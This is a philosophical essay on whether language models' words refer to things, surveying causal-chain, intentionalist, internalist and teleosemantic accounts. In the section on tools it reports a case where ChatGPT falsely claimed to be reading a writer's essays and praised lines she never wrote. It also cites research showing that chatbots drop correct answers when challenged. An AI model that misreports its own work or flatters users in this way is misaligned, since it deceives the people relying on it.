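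Luke has very little else to connect him with Peano. He first came across the name in an article that consisted of one false sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", so his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Luke could be wrong even to infer that people in Peano's day called him "Peano". Both men could have gone by some other name in their lifetimes, and Luke would still be talking about Peano. Luke differs from the ants in that his use of the name goes back to Peano through other people's uses. Knowledge about Peano can't be the difference, because Luke has hardly any.

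Suppose a language model trains on the text Luke read and produces the same false sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen agree with sceptics that the form of a string does not determine what it is about. But the model's "Peano" has the same history as Luke's, and it makes no difference that the model cannot find out that history. Luke does not know the history of his word either, since he thinks it leads back to the man who proved incompleteness.

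This answers the argument from form, but it does not show that the model continues the chain in the right way. Mandelkern and Linzen think that depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community. Their main evidence that it does is that current models seem to converse in ordinary ways. They also consider whether membership requires an intention to use words as the community does. They leave open whether a model could have that intention, but warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children.

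One of Mandelkern and Linzen's smaller examples suggests that history alone cannot settle what a word refers to. In "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the last word could refer to a fruit or a bird. If a person said it, we could ask which she meant. They reply that we can usually tell from the surrounding words, and that researchers have found separate clusters of vectors inside a language model for different senses of the same word. That seems right, but "kiwi" has one history that leads to fruit and another that leads to birds, and both are in the training text. Either the context or something the model has learned selects between them on a given occasion.

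### Izzy's screen

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He appears to become a competent user of it. He sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and responds fairly normally to what other people write. Most of us would presumably say that he had joined our speech community and could refer to Peano, although he has never seen or touched anything we talk about.

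If that is right, only ever encountering text does not rule out reference. The case is less convincing as an analogy for a language model, because Izzy has a human brain and his first message suggests that he wants something. A critic can say that we welcome him into the community because we assume somebody in the chamber means what he writes.

It also matters that Izzy *learned* to use the screen. A second person in an identical chamber might receive the same messages but only ever send back random scraps of them. The words on both screens would come from the same people and have the same history, but few of us would say the second person understood them. So if Izzy's case makes us more willing to credit a machine with understanding, his competence is probably the reason.

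### From names to kinds

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), makes a more definite claim from similar premises. He argues that many expressions in the output of large language models refer, and that when they do, they refer to the same things as when we use them. If a random letter generator happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher", the result would not even be a sentence of English. Koch argues that a language model is different because its training preserves the reference that words already had in the training text.

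He assumes that language models do not have mental states, at least not in the sense that people do. This makes his task harder, but it also means that critics can't refute him just by showing that a model has no beliefs. He must, however, deny that reference requires any intention a model could not form. Mandelkern and Linzen left open whether it does.

Koch's argument begins with proper names and then extends to a much wider class, which he calls "paradigm terms". He returns to the subject in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025), where he describes his claim as covering names and kind terms. According to *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), he means social as well as natural kinds. The extension matters because labels are seldom proper names. "Elm" and "strawberry" are fairly clear candidates for paradigm terms. "High risk" is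 less clear, even if it names a social kind, because a bank may simply define it as a default probability above some threshold. The phrase would then apply to whatever meets the definition, and a chain leading back to typical cases would matter less in determining what it applies to.

The same reply calls Koch's strategy "needlessly controversial". Koch describes the reply's alternative as inspired by J. L. Austin, the philosopher of speech acts, and defends the causal account against it. Other critics reject the chain but still hold that a model's text is meaningful. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, for example, denies that a model's uses of names are connected to human chains of communication, yet holds that the model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false.

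### Meaning by copying

A machine might not need to belong to a speech community. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding new ideas. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism and ask how a model's text could mean anything if the view is true.

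Lederman and Mahowald start from ordinary copying. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", she refers to the poet. The same word in a printed copy of her book also refers to him, as does a photocopy made by accident when a loose page blows into a faulty copier. They say that the biographer's word has *basic* meaning, which by definition only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The copies have *derivative* meaning, which they get from their causal connection to the original.

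Lederman and Mahowald then apply this to n-gram models, simple language models that choose each word based on the previous *n* − 1 words. If *n* is very large, say 1,000, the model ends up copying passages from its training text, and those passages keep their meaning. At the other extreme, a unigram model (*n* = 1) ignores the previous words. They picture it as repeatedly choosing a written word at random from the training text and copying it. Every "Shakespeare" it copies refers to Shakespeare, just as a photocopied one does.

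The unigram model will very occasionally produce the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald hold that each word has its meaning but the string as a whole does not, because the words came together by accident. Models that look back one or two words are closer to the borderline. Such a model may write "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote", without directly connecting the playwright to the plays.

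Modern language models write new sentences all the time, so copying whole passages can't explain what those sentences mean. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that swaps the names in a sentence, turning the line about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is new and false, but meaningful. Its words and structure come from the training text.

They consider whether a model's sentences might be meaningful because it carries over grammar from its training text. But grammatical sentences can still be nonsense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". They suggest that the model has to carry over intelligibility, so that it writes intelligible text *because* people did. As a rough test, they ask what the model would write if its training text were gibberish. They find it extremely plausible that it would write gibberish too, though they report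 no experiment and do not analyse intelligibility further.

On their account, even a machine that only copies words at random can produce single words that refer, and critics may well conclude that the standard is too permissive to show whether a machine understands. But new sentences have to meet a higher standard. The unigram model and a modern language model can be trained on exactly the same text, but only the modern model produces meaningful new sentences, because only it has learned enough about how words go together.

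We can also reach different conclusions about the same output depending on whether we appeal to copying or anchoring. After the clerk replaces "high risk" with "blue", the screen displays a copy of a word for a colour, but on Cappelen and Dever's account the output behind that word is still about risk.

### Who is Marion Starlight?

Copying is harder to use as an explanation when a model refers to someone by a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state only true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody in the training text had called him that,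 so there was no earlier use from which the name could inherit its reference.

Lederman and Mahowald describe a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and then uses the names to describe it. Here even the things named did not exist until the model produced them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this, but said much more work was needed to establish how reliably models do it.

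Someone who thinks of models as libraries could look for a person elsewhere in the process to supply the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

- *The raters who gave feedback in training.* They expect that models without such feedback would do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- *The developers.* A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning.
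- *The user who asked for the name.* A random process could produce the same request by chance, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- *The reader.* They find this the most promising option, and trace it to Cappelen and Dever. But a reader can find a sentence in wind-blown sand equally intelligible, so the theory needs some other way to tell the two apart.

They are most interested in the explanation that the model itself intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationism, a theory of mind they think could be true, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives that theory some credence should count the new names as some evidence that language models have such states.

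This might support the claim that machines refer, but not the view that a chain of earlier uses is enough. In Kripke's terms, introducing the name "Marion Starlight" requires a new naming ceremony, which somebody has to perform. If the model performed it, it relied on what it had stored about Robespierre.

### Who claims what

These arguments support different conclusions, and it is easy to credit their authors with more than they claim.

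| Source | Do the machine's words or outputs refer, or have content? | Does the machine itself refer? | Does it understand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and Dever | They propose a way in which outputs could have content, and say they have not refuted sceptics | SmartCredit can refer to Lucie, if she is the main source of its information | They leave this open |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | They think the case for reference is good but not decisive | They set this aside | They make no claim |
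| Koch | Yes, for many names and kind terms | He sets this aside | Neither of his two main claims concerns this |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes, derivatively, with new names as a harder case | New names are some evidence of beliefs and intentions | Their account does not require it, and they are open to the answer being no |

The entry for Cappelen and Dever needs some qualification, because their arguments about anchoring support only the claim that outputs can have content. Early in the book they ask whether SmartCredit understands "credit worthiness", and whether that would involve understanding money and borrowing. They say such questions become pressing if their conclusions are correct. In the last chapter, however, they write as if they had already argued that AI systems can have "conceptual competency". If competency includes understanding, they need a separate argument for it.

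Lederman and Mahowald argue most explicitly that a system can produce meaningful words without understanding them, since photocopiers do. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* takes a similar position. It accepts that language models may inherit a derivative kind of reference through their training text, but denies that the causal chain establishes human understanding.

None of these authors claims that the causal chain is enough for understanding. Perhaps the best argument for that claim from their work is that the chain makes a language model a member of a speech community. As a member, the model might have concepts that it only partly grasps, like Burge's patient with arthritis, and partly grasping a concept involves some understanding. But Mandelkern and Linzen's evidence for membership is that models converse in ordinary ways, which they can do only because their training succeeded. A faulty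 training program could process the same text, change the weights in response to every label, and still produce a model that outputs gibberish. That model would have the same causal connection to the same authors, but no comparable claim to be a member of their community.

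## The view that the learner must also intend or be able to use the word

Defenders of causal chains take the idea from Kripke and Putnam, but neither thought a causal link was enough. Kripke required an intention from everyone who receives a name. Putnam, when discussing machines, required an ability to connect words with things through perception and action. A machine could meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

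### An aardvark called Napoleon

On Kripke's account, a name's reference passes from speaker to speaker only if everyone who learns the name intends to keep its reference the same. He gives the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit a pet aardvark. An unbroken causal chain connects the owner's use of the name to the emperor, but the owner uses it to refer to the aardvark.

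Training gives a model the causal link, but it is much less obvious that it gives the model the intention. Ostertag's (2025) reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, *Language Models and Externalism*, starts from this point. He notes that Kripke sometimes spoke of a causal connection between a present use and the original naming, but avoided causal language when he explained how reference passes from one person to the next. On this reading, Ostertag's own use of "Nixon" refers to Nixon because the person he learned the name from used it for Nixon, and because Ostertag intends to refer to the same man. Without the intention, this becomes what Ostertag calls naive externalism, the view that the history of a name alone grounds its reference. He grants that Mandelkern and Linzen never quite endorse this view, though they think it a promising way to show that models' words refer.

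One could reject Kripke's condition, as Koch must. A defender might say that the aardvark's owner broke the chain by holding a new naming ceremony, and that the old reference continues by default when nobody does that. A model that repeats "Napoleon" has not given the name to anything new, so its word would still refer to the emperor. This reply seems reasonable, but the same default would apply to a parrot. At most, it shows that the words refer to someone, and it leaves open whether the model or parrot producing them does.

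### Why "water" does not mean oxygen

Ostertag's main argument relies on a theory of explanation rather than on what Kripke said. On this theory, "Why did this happen?" is always short for "Why did this happen rather than that?" For example, only people with untreated syphilis get the disease paresis. Suppose that, of John, José and Maryan, only John had untreated syphilis and only he got paresis. His syphilis explains why he got paresis and they didn't, even though only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis get it. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Ostertag says that a good answer must cite a cause of the first outcome that has no counterpart in the history of the other.

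The history of the word "water" on Earth explains why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because H2O played a part in that history and XYZ did not. But the history doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone ever pointed to also contained oxygen, so oxygen played just as large a part.

Ostertag tries several repairs. Tracing the word back to its first use doesn't help, because oxygen was present then too. Saying that ordinary speakers rely on chemists doesn't help either, because chemists who use "water" around H2O are also around oxygen. The repair can't assume that chemists use the word only for pure samples, because they ask for glasses of drinking water like everyone else. Even in the laboratory, as the philosopher Michael Weisberg has observed, a chemist who wants a warm water bath uses "water" less exactly than one running an experiment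 sensitive to isotopes. And if ordinary speakers rely only on the right subset of chemists' uses, we need to explain how they single out that subset without appealing to their beliefs and intentions.

Labels raise the same difficulty. Everyone whose file an annotator marked "high risk" was also a loan applicant, an adult and a customer of the bank, so the label's history leads back to all these properties. Cappelen and Dever's better version of anchoring therefore had to appeal to what the annotator, Pat, meant.

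An externalist could object that a theory of reference need not answer every question about why a word refers to one thing rather than another. Ostertag replies that "because the word traces back to H2O" explains nothing once we notice that the word also traces back to oxygen.

I think this argument succeeds if a word's history consists only of causal links, but it doesn't single out machines, because people's use of "water" faces the oxygen question too. Putnam's work suggests an answer. Someone who explains "water" by pointing at a glass of it means the same *liquid* as this, which excludes oxygen. If earlier speakers' intentions count as part of a word's history, they might settle what "water" is about for everyone who picks it up later, including models. Ostertag stays neutral on richer kinds of externalism. He accepts that models' words could refer if models can have the relevant intentions,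 or if reference doesn't require deferring to other people's usage, but he doubts that either is the case.

### Thick and thin intentions

Kripke's condition is harder or easier to meet depending on what the speaker must intend. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick version from a thin one. In the thick version, a speaker's word refers to something if and only if she intends it to refer to whatever fits her substantive beliefs about that thing. Luke's text message about Peano is a counterexample to the thick version, because he intends to refer to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete but still refers to Peano.

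In the thin version, the speaker only has to intend the word to refer to whatever its history in her community makes it refer to. Even this is too demanding if she must consciously think about her speech community, since hardly anybody does. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore consider requiring only that she implicitly represent herself as part of a community and implicitly intend to follow its usage. They think a child who can't say anything coherent about reference may still meet this requirement. Luke meets it, the ants don't, and language models are a much harder case.

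The comparison with children is a good answer to anyone who demands explicit thoughts about reference, but it is less helpful for the lighter requirement. A toddler who calls a cow "doggy" is looking at the cow, wants her father to look too, and may try a different word when he says "cow". These are reasons to credit her with an intention that don't depend on how well she talks. For a model trained only on text, the main evidence is the text it produces and whatever researchers can find inside it.

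Keeping track of what people are trying to do helps to predict what they write, and there is suggestive evidence that language models do this. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tested six models from four families, including their base versions, with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. In all six, the probe could distinguish users who wanted something they shared to be recognised from those who wanted it evaluated. Another probe distinguished users who wanted support from those who wanted help. Yet three of the six models did not act on the user's intention by default. A typical failure is to criticise the code when someone just wants to share a finished project.

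This is some evidence that a model trained on text can pick up what people mean to communicate. But it is one study by an independent researcher, and it concerns the user's intentions, whereas Kripke's condition requires the model to have an intention of its own. A model could represent a user's intention without having one itself, just as a biographer can represent Napoleon's intention to invade Russia without sharing it.

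Mandelkern and Linzen list things that intending might require and that models might lack, such as consciousness, a representation of oneself, or goals of one's own, but they leave the question open. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe research finding that chatbots frequently give up correct answers when challenged and often repeat users' mistaken preconceptions. A speaker who intended to follow the community's usage should sometimes keep to it when one person gets a word wrong. But the research mostly wasn't about word meanings, and people also give in to pressure, so I'd treat it as weak evidence against even a thin intention.

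If a model did intend to use a word as its human labellers do, that might be enough for it to refer, but it would not be enough for it to understand. Somebody who has just heard physicists mention "quarks" can intend to use the word exactly as they do while having no idea what a quark is.

### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Other critics think that even the model's words are meaningless without the right intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues for this view.

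1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it has certain communicative intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.

If both are true, a chatbot that gets the capital of Spain wrong has not even said something false.

The defence of the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita thinks that a flying mammal is stuck in the window, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment, so they take her to have said something true. The paper claims that she said something false, and that most people would probably agree. Since the situation favours the sporting reading, Sita's intention must make her sentence about an animal. Similarly, the speaker's intention settles who is meant in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses,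 and either could own them. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

The paper extends the premise to all words by arguing that marks have no meaning by themselves and that infinitely many possible languages could use them. Conventions give them meanings, but a speaker still has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. For example, "boot" is footwear in Canada and can be part of a car in Britain. A speaker also can't make a word mean something just by intending it. If Sita tells Canadians in Toronto that there is something in the boot, she can't mean the boot of a car, because she has no reason to think they will understand.

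Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise. They think human language already works through social conventions and fairly mechanical processing, and that people's words can mean something other than what they have in mind. If I intend to write "turn left" but write "turn right", my note still means "turn right". On their view meaning is "a low bar", and a chatbot's sentence can have meaning without any intentions behind it. They set aside the harder question of whether the chatbot itself means anything.

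The mistaken note suggests that words don't generally get their meanings from intention, though intention may still be needed to choose between two meanings of "bat". Context often seems to be enough for that. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On the paper's view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in that answer. Readers give it an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they choose the animal because that reading is relevant and likely to be informative. I find this hard to accept. If the answer had been that penguins are flying mammals, most of us would call it false, and we wouldn't feel that we were pretending.

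### Do models have implicit attitudes?

The second premise is more relevant to understanding, because it concerns what is inside the model. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in having internal concepts that correspond to English expressions and reflect what those expressions contribute to the truth of sentences. Her implicit intention consists in one of those concepts causing her to speak. If a thought about the flying mammal leads her to say "bat", she intends to talk about the mammal. Neither the beliefs nor the intention requires conscious thoughts about conventions. A child could easily meet this standard, so applying it to machines doesn't hold them to a higher standard than people.

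The paper gives several reasons to think that models do not meet this requirement. One is that they process text in pieces, or tokens, that need not be units of meaning. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into these pieces before the model processes it. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, which makes processing efficient. Each token then gets a number, and "bat" gets the same number and the same vector whether it means the animal or the cricket bat.

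That is right about the model's starting vector, but the model then adjusts this vector using the surrounding words. These adjusted vectors form the clusters Mandelkern and Linzen cite, one for each sense of a word, so information missing from the token can reappear inside the model.

Another reason is that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, can also learn from images, brain scans or protein data. It operates only on vectors, and the paper concludes that it has no way of knowing whether they encode language or "the brain activity of a fish". But this argument is about the design, and a trained network may represent much that the design doesn't specify. Nerve cells all over the brain exchange similar electrical signals, yet people can tell sights from sounds.

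The paper also compares how Sita and a model would answer a question about getting from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and says so because she believes it. The model calculates which tokens are likely to come next. That description of the model is accurate, but it leaves open whether the model relies partly on something it has stored about stations and trains to calculate those probabilities. If it does, the contrast with Sita is much weaker.

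I think the best of these reasons is about randomness. A chatbot usually draws each token at random from its probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the score for "Yes" is 1 and the score for "No" is 0, and ignore all other tokens. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.7, which the paper reports as roughly the best setting, they are 0.81 and 0.19. Almost one reply in five then starts with "No", and since each token affects those that follow, the rest of the reply may support that answer.

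Sita might word her answer in many ways, but they would all express the same belief. If a model produces a defence of whichever answer is drawn, it is hard to believe that it intended that answer beforehand. This is much less of a problem when the model strongly favours one answer. If the gap between the scores were 7 instead of 1, the less likely answer would come up about once in 22,000 replies at the same temperature. So the argument may show that some outputs lack a settled intention, but not that all do.

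I don't think general facts about tokenisers and sampling can establish the second premise. On the paper's own account of implicit attitudes, the premise's truth depends on what training has produced inside a particular model and whether that drives its outputs. The paper also assumes that models learn only from text, which makes the premise harder to apply to models that learn from images too.

Its criticism of a purely causal account is more convincing. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model stores one starting vector for the name. If a famous boxer is the main source of the information connected with that vector, then a theory on which a name refers to the main source implies that the name refers to the boxer, even when the system is telling another Muhammad his credit score. The theory needs to let the current context affect what the name refers to.

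### Tokens, words and people

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. They accept that the causal story may apply to some extent to proper names and natural-kind terms, such as "Peano" and "water", but warn against extending it to other words. They think the history of "democracy" or "love" begins with concepts in people's minds rather than an object that somebody named. What words such as "here" and "us" refer to depends on where the speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind, and it is unclear how to determine either for a language model. "High risk" looks more like "democracy" than "water", because nobody ever pointed at a sample of high risk.

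They also object that the tokens a model handles are not words with a history of use. The tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". People have used "motionlessness" to talk about things, but it would be hard to find anyone who has used "lessness" that way, so that token seems to have no reference to pass on.

I don't think this breaks the chain. A fax machine divides a page into dots that don't refer to anyone, but the names on the page that comes out still refer to the people the sender wrote about. However, a fax machine puts the dots back in their original places by a fixed rule, while a language model puts tokens into new sequences, and whether "lessness" follows "motion" in a sensible sentence depends on what the model has learned. The objection is therefore a reason to think that a model can carry on a word's history only if training has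 gone well.

Baggio and Murphy's most basic objection is that only people refer, and they use words to do it. They point out that Luke's text message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and that the difference is the reader's suspicion that someone meant something by the text. But a virus on Luke's phone could have produced the message, and then that suspicion would be wrong. Whether the suspicion is right therefore seems to depend on where the message came from, which is separate from what happens in the reader.

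They also imagine a model trained on ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences, which becomes as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think this would obviously have no philosophical significance. An externalist can agree, because the ants' sentences have no history of use, and could even take the case as support for the view that fluency alone doesn't give words their reference.

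Baggio and Murphy still want to call a chatbot's statements true or false, since people rely on them. They suggest that a machine's summary of research on electrons can be *about* electrons even though neither the machine nor its words refer to them. The summary is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. This view is closer to Mandelkern and Linzen's than it first appears, because the machine's text gets its subject from the way people use "electron". But Baggio and Murphy are much more negative about the machine itself, since they hold that language models lack the mental structures that connect language with the world in people.

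### Putnam's conversation machine

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam adapts Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Putnam's "Turing Test for Reference" uses the same sort of conversation to decide whether the partner's words refer to what ours do. He argues that a machine could use words well enough to pass the test perfectly without referring to anything.

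Putnam's machine has no eyes, ears or hands and can only exchange messages. It can talk fluently about apples, but it couldn't recognise one or pick one up. People have what Putnam calls language entry rules, which take them from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and language exit rules, which take them from saying "I am going to buy some apples" to buying some. The machine has neither, so he regards its conversation as "syntactic play". Two such machines could keep talking to each other forever, even if the rest of the world disappeared.

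Putnam anticipates the reply that the machine is linked to apples through its designers. In a world without apples, they would presumably have written a different program, whereas an ant that happens to trace Winston Churchill's profile in the sand would have traced the same line if Churchill had never existed. Putnam accepts that this is a causal connection, but thinks it much too weak for reference. It is logically possible, though wildly improbable, for the same machine to have existed without any apples. More importantly, the machine is insensitive to whether apples *continue* to exist, and would produce the same sentences if they all vanished tomorrow.

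This is about as close as either founder comes to rejecting the idea that a link through other people is enough. His first reason seems weak, because an equally improbable accident could produce a duplicate of any human speaker. The second is better but needs some care. If apples vanished while a scientist was spending the winter in Antarctica, she too would go on using the word "apple" as before, and it would still refer to apples. But she would find out when she got home, whereas Putnam's machine never could.

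A language model has a richer link to apples than Putnam's machine had, through the people whose writing about apples went into its training text. If apples vanished, people would write about it, and developers could train a new model on that writing. But an existing model that nobody updated would be as insensitive to the change as Putnam's machine. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives designers a larger role, and suggests that their intentions could provide a derivative kind of reference. Those intentions might give a machine's words meaning, as a thermometer's makers give meaning to its numbers, but Putnam was asking whether the machine itself refers.

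Putnam allowed other people to connect his word "elm" with elms but didn't allow the designers to do the same for the machine, probably because his own ignorance was limited to particular words. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could see trees and ask a gardener which one was the elm. The machine has no such connection to things in the world for any of its words.

Putnam also thought that having inputs and outputs is not enough, because it matters what they connect to. In the same chapter, he discusses brains in a vat that have always been connected to a computer that gives them the experiences of an ordinary life. They have something like perception and action, but no contact with real trees, even through other people, and Putnam denies that their word "tree" refers to trees as ours does.

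### Classifiers, cameras and tools

An image classifier links apples to the word "apple". It outputs the label when shown a photograph of an apple, and if apples vanished, new photographs would rarely produce that output. So Putnam's complaint about insensitivity doesn't apply to it, although it is far simpler than his conversation machine. But it lacks an exit rule, since the classifier itself does nothing with the label.

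We could add a rule linking the word to an action by putting the classifier above a conveyor belt, with a gate that pushes a fruit into a crate whenever the output is "apple". The sorter would then have simple rules linking fruit to words and words to actions, but few people would say that it understands the word "apple". It would work equally well if the label were "blue". This is consistent with Putnam's argument, which treats the absence of both rules as a reason to deny reference but doesn't claim that any device with both must refer. In people, the rules also belong to a large system in which "apple" is connected with "fruit", "hungry" and "buy". The sorter lacks that system. A language model trained only on text has much of it, but has no rules linking its words to objects or actions.

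Many current chatbots have some of each, since they accept photographs, search the web and operate other software. If a user sends a photograph of an empty fruit bowl and asks for apples, and the chatbot orders apples that are then delivered, Putnam's argument as he stated it doesn't apply to that chatbot's use of "apple". The chatbot's other words don't each need their own connection to the world, because Putnam allowed that we can refer to things we have never encountered if we can describe them in terms of things we have encountered.

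But a system can have such a route without using it. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent and given it links to them, and it responded with warm praise. When she asked whether it was really reading the essays, it replied "I am actually reading them" and admired lines that she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. It carried on the conversation just as it might have if they didn't exist, as Putnam said his machine would.

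They implicitly contrast this with the experience of the journalist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two odd days. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen real options, and he enrolled his children in one. The names in that output were connected to actual camps well enough for him to act on them, although Klein did the enrolling himself. A chatbot's words can therefore have a working connection to things in one conversation and lack it in another, and the fluency of the text does not reliably show whether the connection is there.

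The small credit classifier is harder to place. It receives facts about a borrower from a file that people compiled, so it has a kind of indirect entry route. If the bank automatically refuses everyone the classifier labels "high risk", there is also a route from the label to an action. But the bank set up that rule, and the classifier would calculate the same scores if the bank used them to offer people larger loans.

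## The view that training must give the label a function

The bank's use of the scores makes no difference inside the small credit classifier, so to find out what its output is about, we might do better to ask how it got its weights. According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on the function that selection or training gave it. On these theories, a causal link to labellers matters only if it shaped what the machine's states do.

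### Frogs, flies and weights

A frog shoots out its tongue at a passing fly, and also at a drifting speck of dirt. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses this familiar example to explain what teleosemantics is for. We want to say that the frog mistook the dirt for a fly. But dirt and flies cause the same state in its brain, so if that state were about whatever causes it, the frog would have made no mistake.

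A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals to survive, so only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. On the selected-effects theory of function, pumping is therefore the heart's function, even in a heart that can no longer pump. Similarly, frogs have the brain state because it helped their ancestors to catch flies. When dirt triggers it, the state fails to perform its function, and the frog misrepresents the dirt as a fly.

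It is not obvious what the frog's state was selected to track, and this difficulty will matter for machines. The state helped ancestral frogs when it coincided with flies, but on those occasions it also coincided with food and with small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply teleosemantics to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They think worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided if a theory of content is meant to explain behaviour scientifically.

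Most versions of teleosemantics allow that learning, as well as evolution, can create functions. Gradient descent preserves what has worked, as natural selection does, although it adjusts a single network rather than a population of frogs. The first correction to the credit classifier raised the weights on both missed payments and years in the job. If missed payments go with the annotators' "high risk" marks across thousands of files, and years in the job do not, later corrections will keep the weight on missed payments high and lower the weight on years in the job. The weight on missed payments then has its value because that value helped the classifier match the marks.

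This view requires more than a causal chain. The faulty training program described earlier changes a model's weights in response to every label and still produces gibberish. The labels caused those weights, but no state persisted because of the information it carried, so none acquired the function of carrying it. Teleosemantics also implies that a model that accidentally ended up with the same weights as a trained model would lack content that the trained model has.

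### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière begin with a puzzle from 1990, when the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether a system that knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead it only to more Chinese words. Harnad was worried about programs that manipulate symbols, but language models, which compute with vectors, seem to face the same problem. Their vectors are related to one another in many ways, but it is unclear what relates any of them to things in the world such as dogs or uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

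Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different relations:

- *Referential* grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about, as the word "Paris" is connected with the city.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it with perceptual or motor representations in the same system. For "football", these might include representations of kicking.
- *Relational* grounding connects it with other words, such as "bachelor" with "unmarried".
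- *Communicative* grounding is what two speakers achieve when they adjust to each other until they mean the same thing by an expression.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects it with a store of information. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, looked up symptoms in a base of medical rules.

Only the first of these, referential grounding, connects words to something other than more representations. A stored image of a dog is itself a representation, so connecting "dog" with the image doesn't explain what the image is about, and the same goes for an entry in a knowledge base. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved. *Meaning and understanding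 in large language models* (2023) questions whether the demand for referential grounding is justified at all.

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for grounding. A system's internal states must stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information.

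Language models meet the first condition fairly easily. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and text carries information about the world because people write about what they find there. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in this kind of chain. They don't think the chain is enough for representation, though, because every effect carries information about its cause. If carrying information were enough, smoke would represent fire even where nothing used it.

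### What ratings might add

The second condition is harder to meet because a language model's most obvious function is to predict the next word, and success at this depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its proximate function. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting words, and that some of these concern the world.

Their main argument is about the later stage of training, in which people compare a model's replies. In their simplified example, judges choose the reply in each pair with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Developers then use direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less probable without letting the model drift too far from its earlier behaviour.

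Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and one reply names Canberra and the other Sydney. The judges choose Canberra, and training then favours the internal states that led to that reply. Over many such comparisons, states that carry information about the world persist because that information helps the model produce true replies. Whether a state performs its function then depends on the facts, such as which city is Australia's capital, as well as on what people tend to write.

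A model that often makes things up can still have states with this function, just as the frog's state is still about flies when dirt triggers it. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that judges often look for helpfulness and harmlessness too, which also depend on what happens outside the text.

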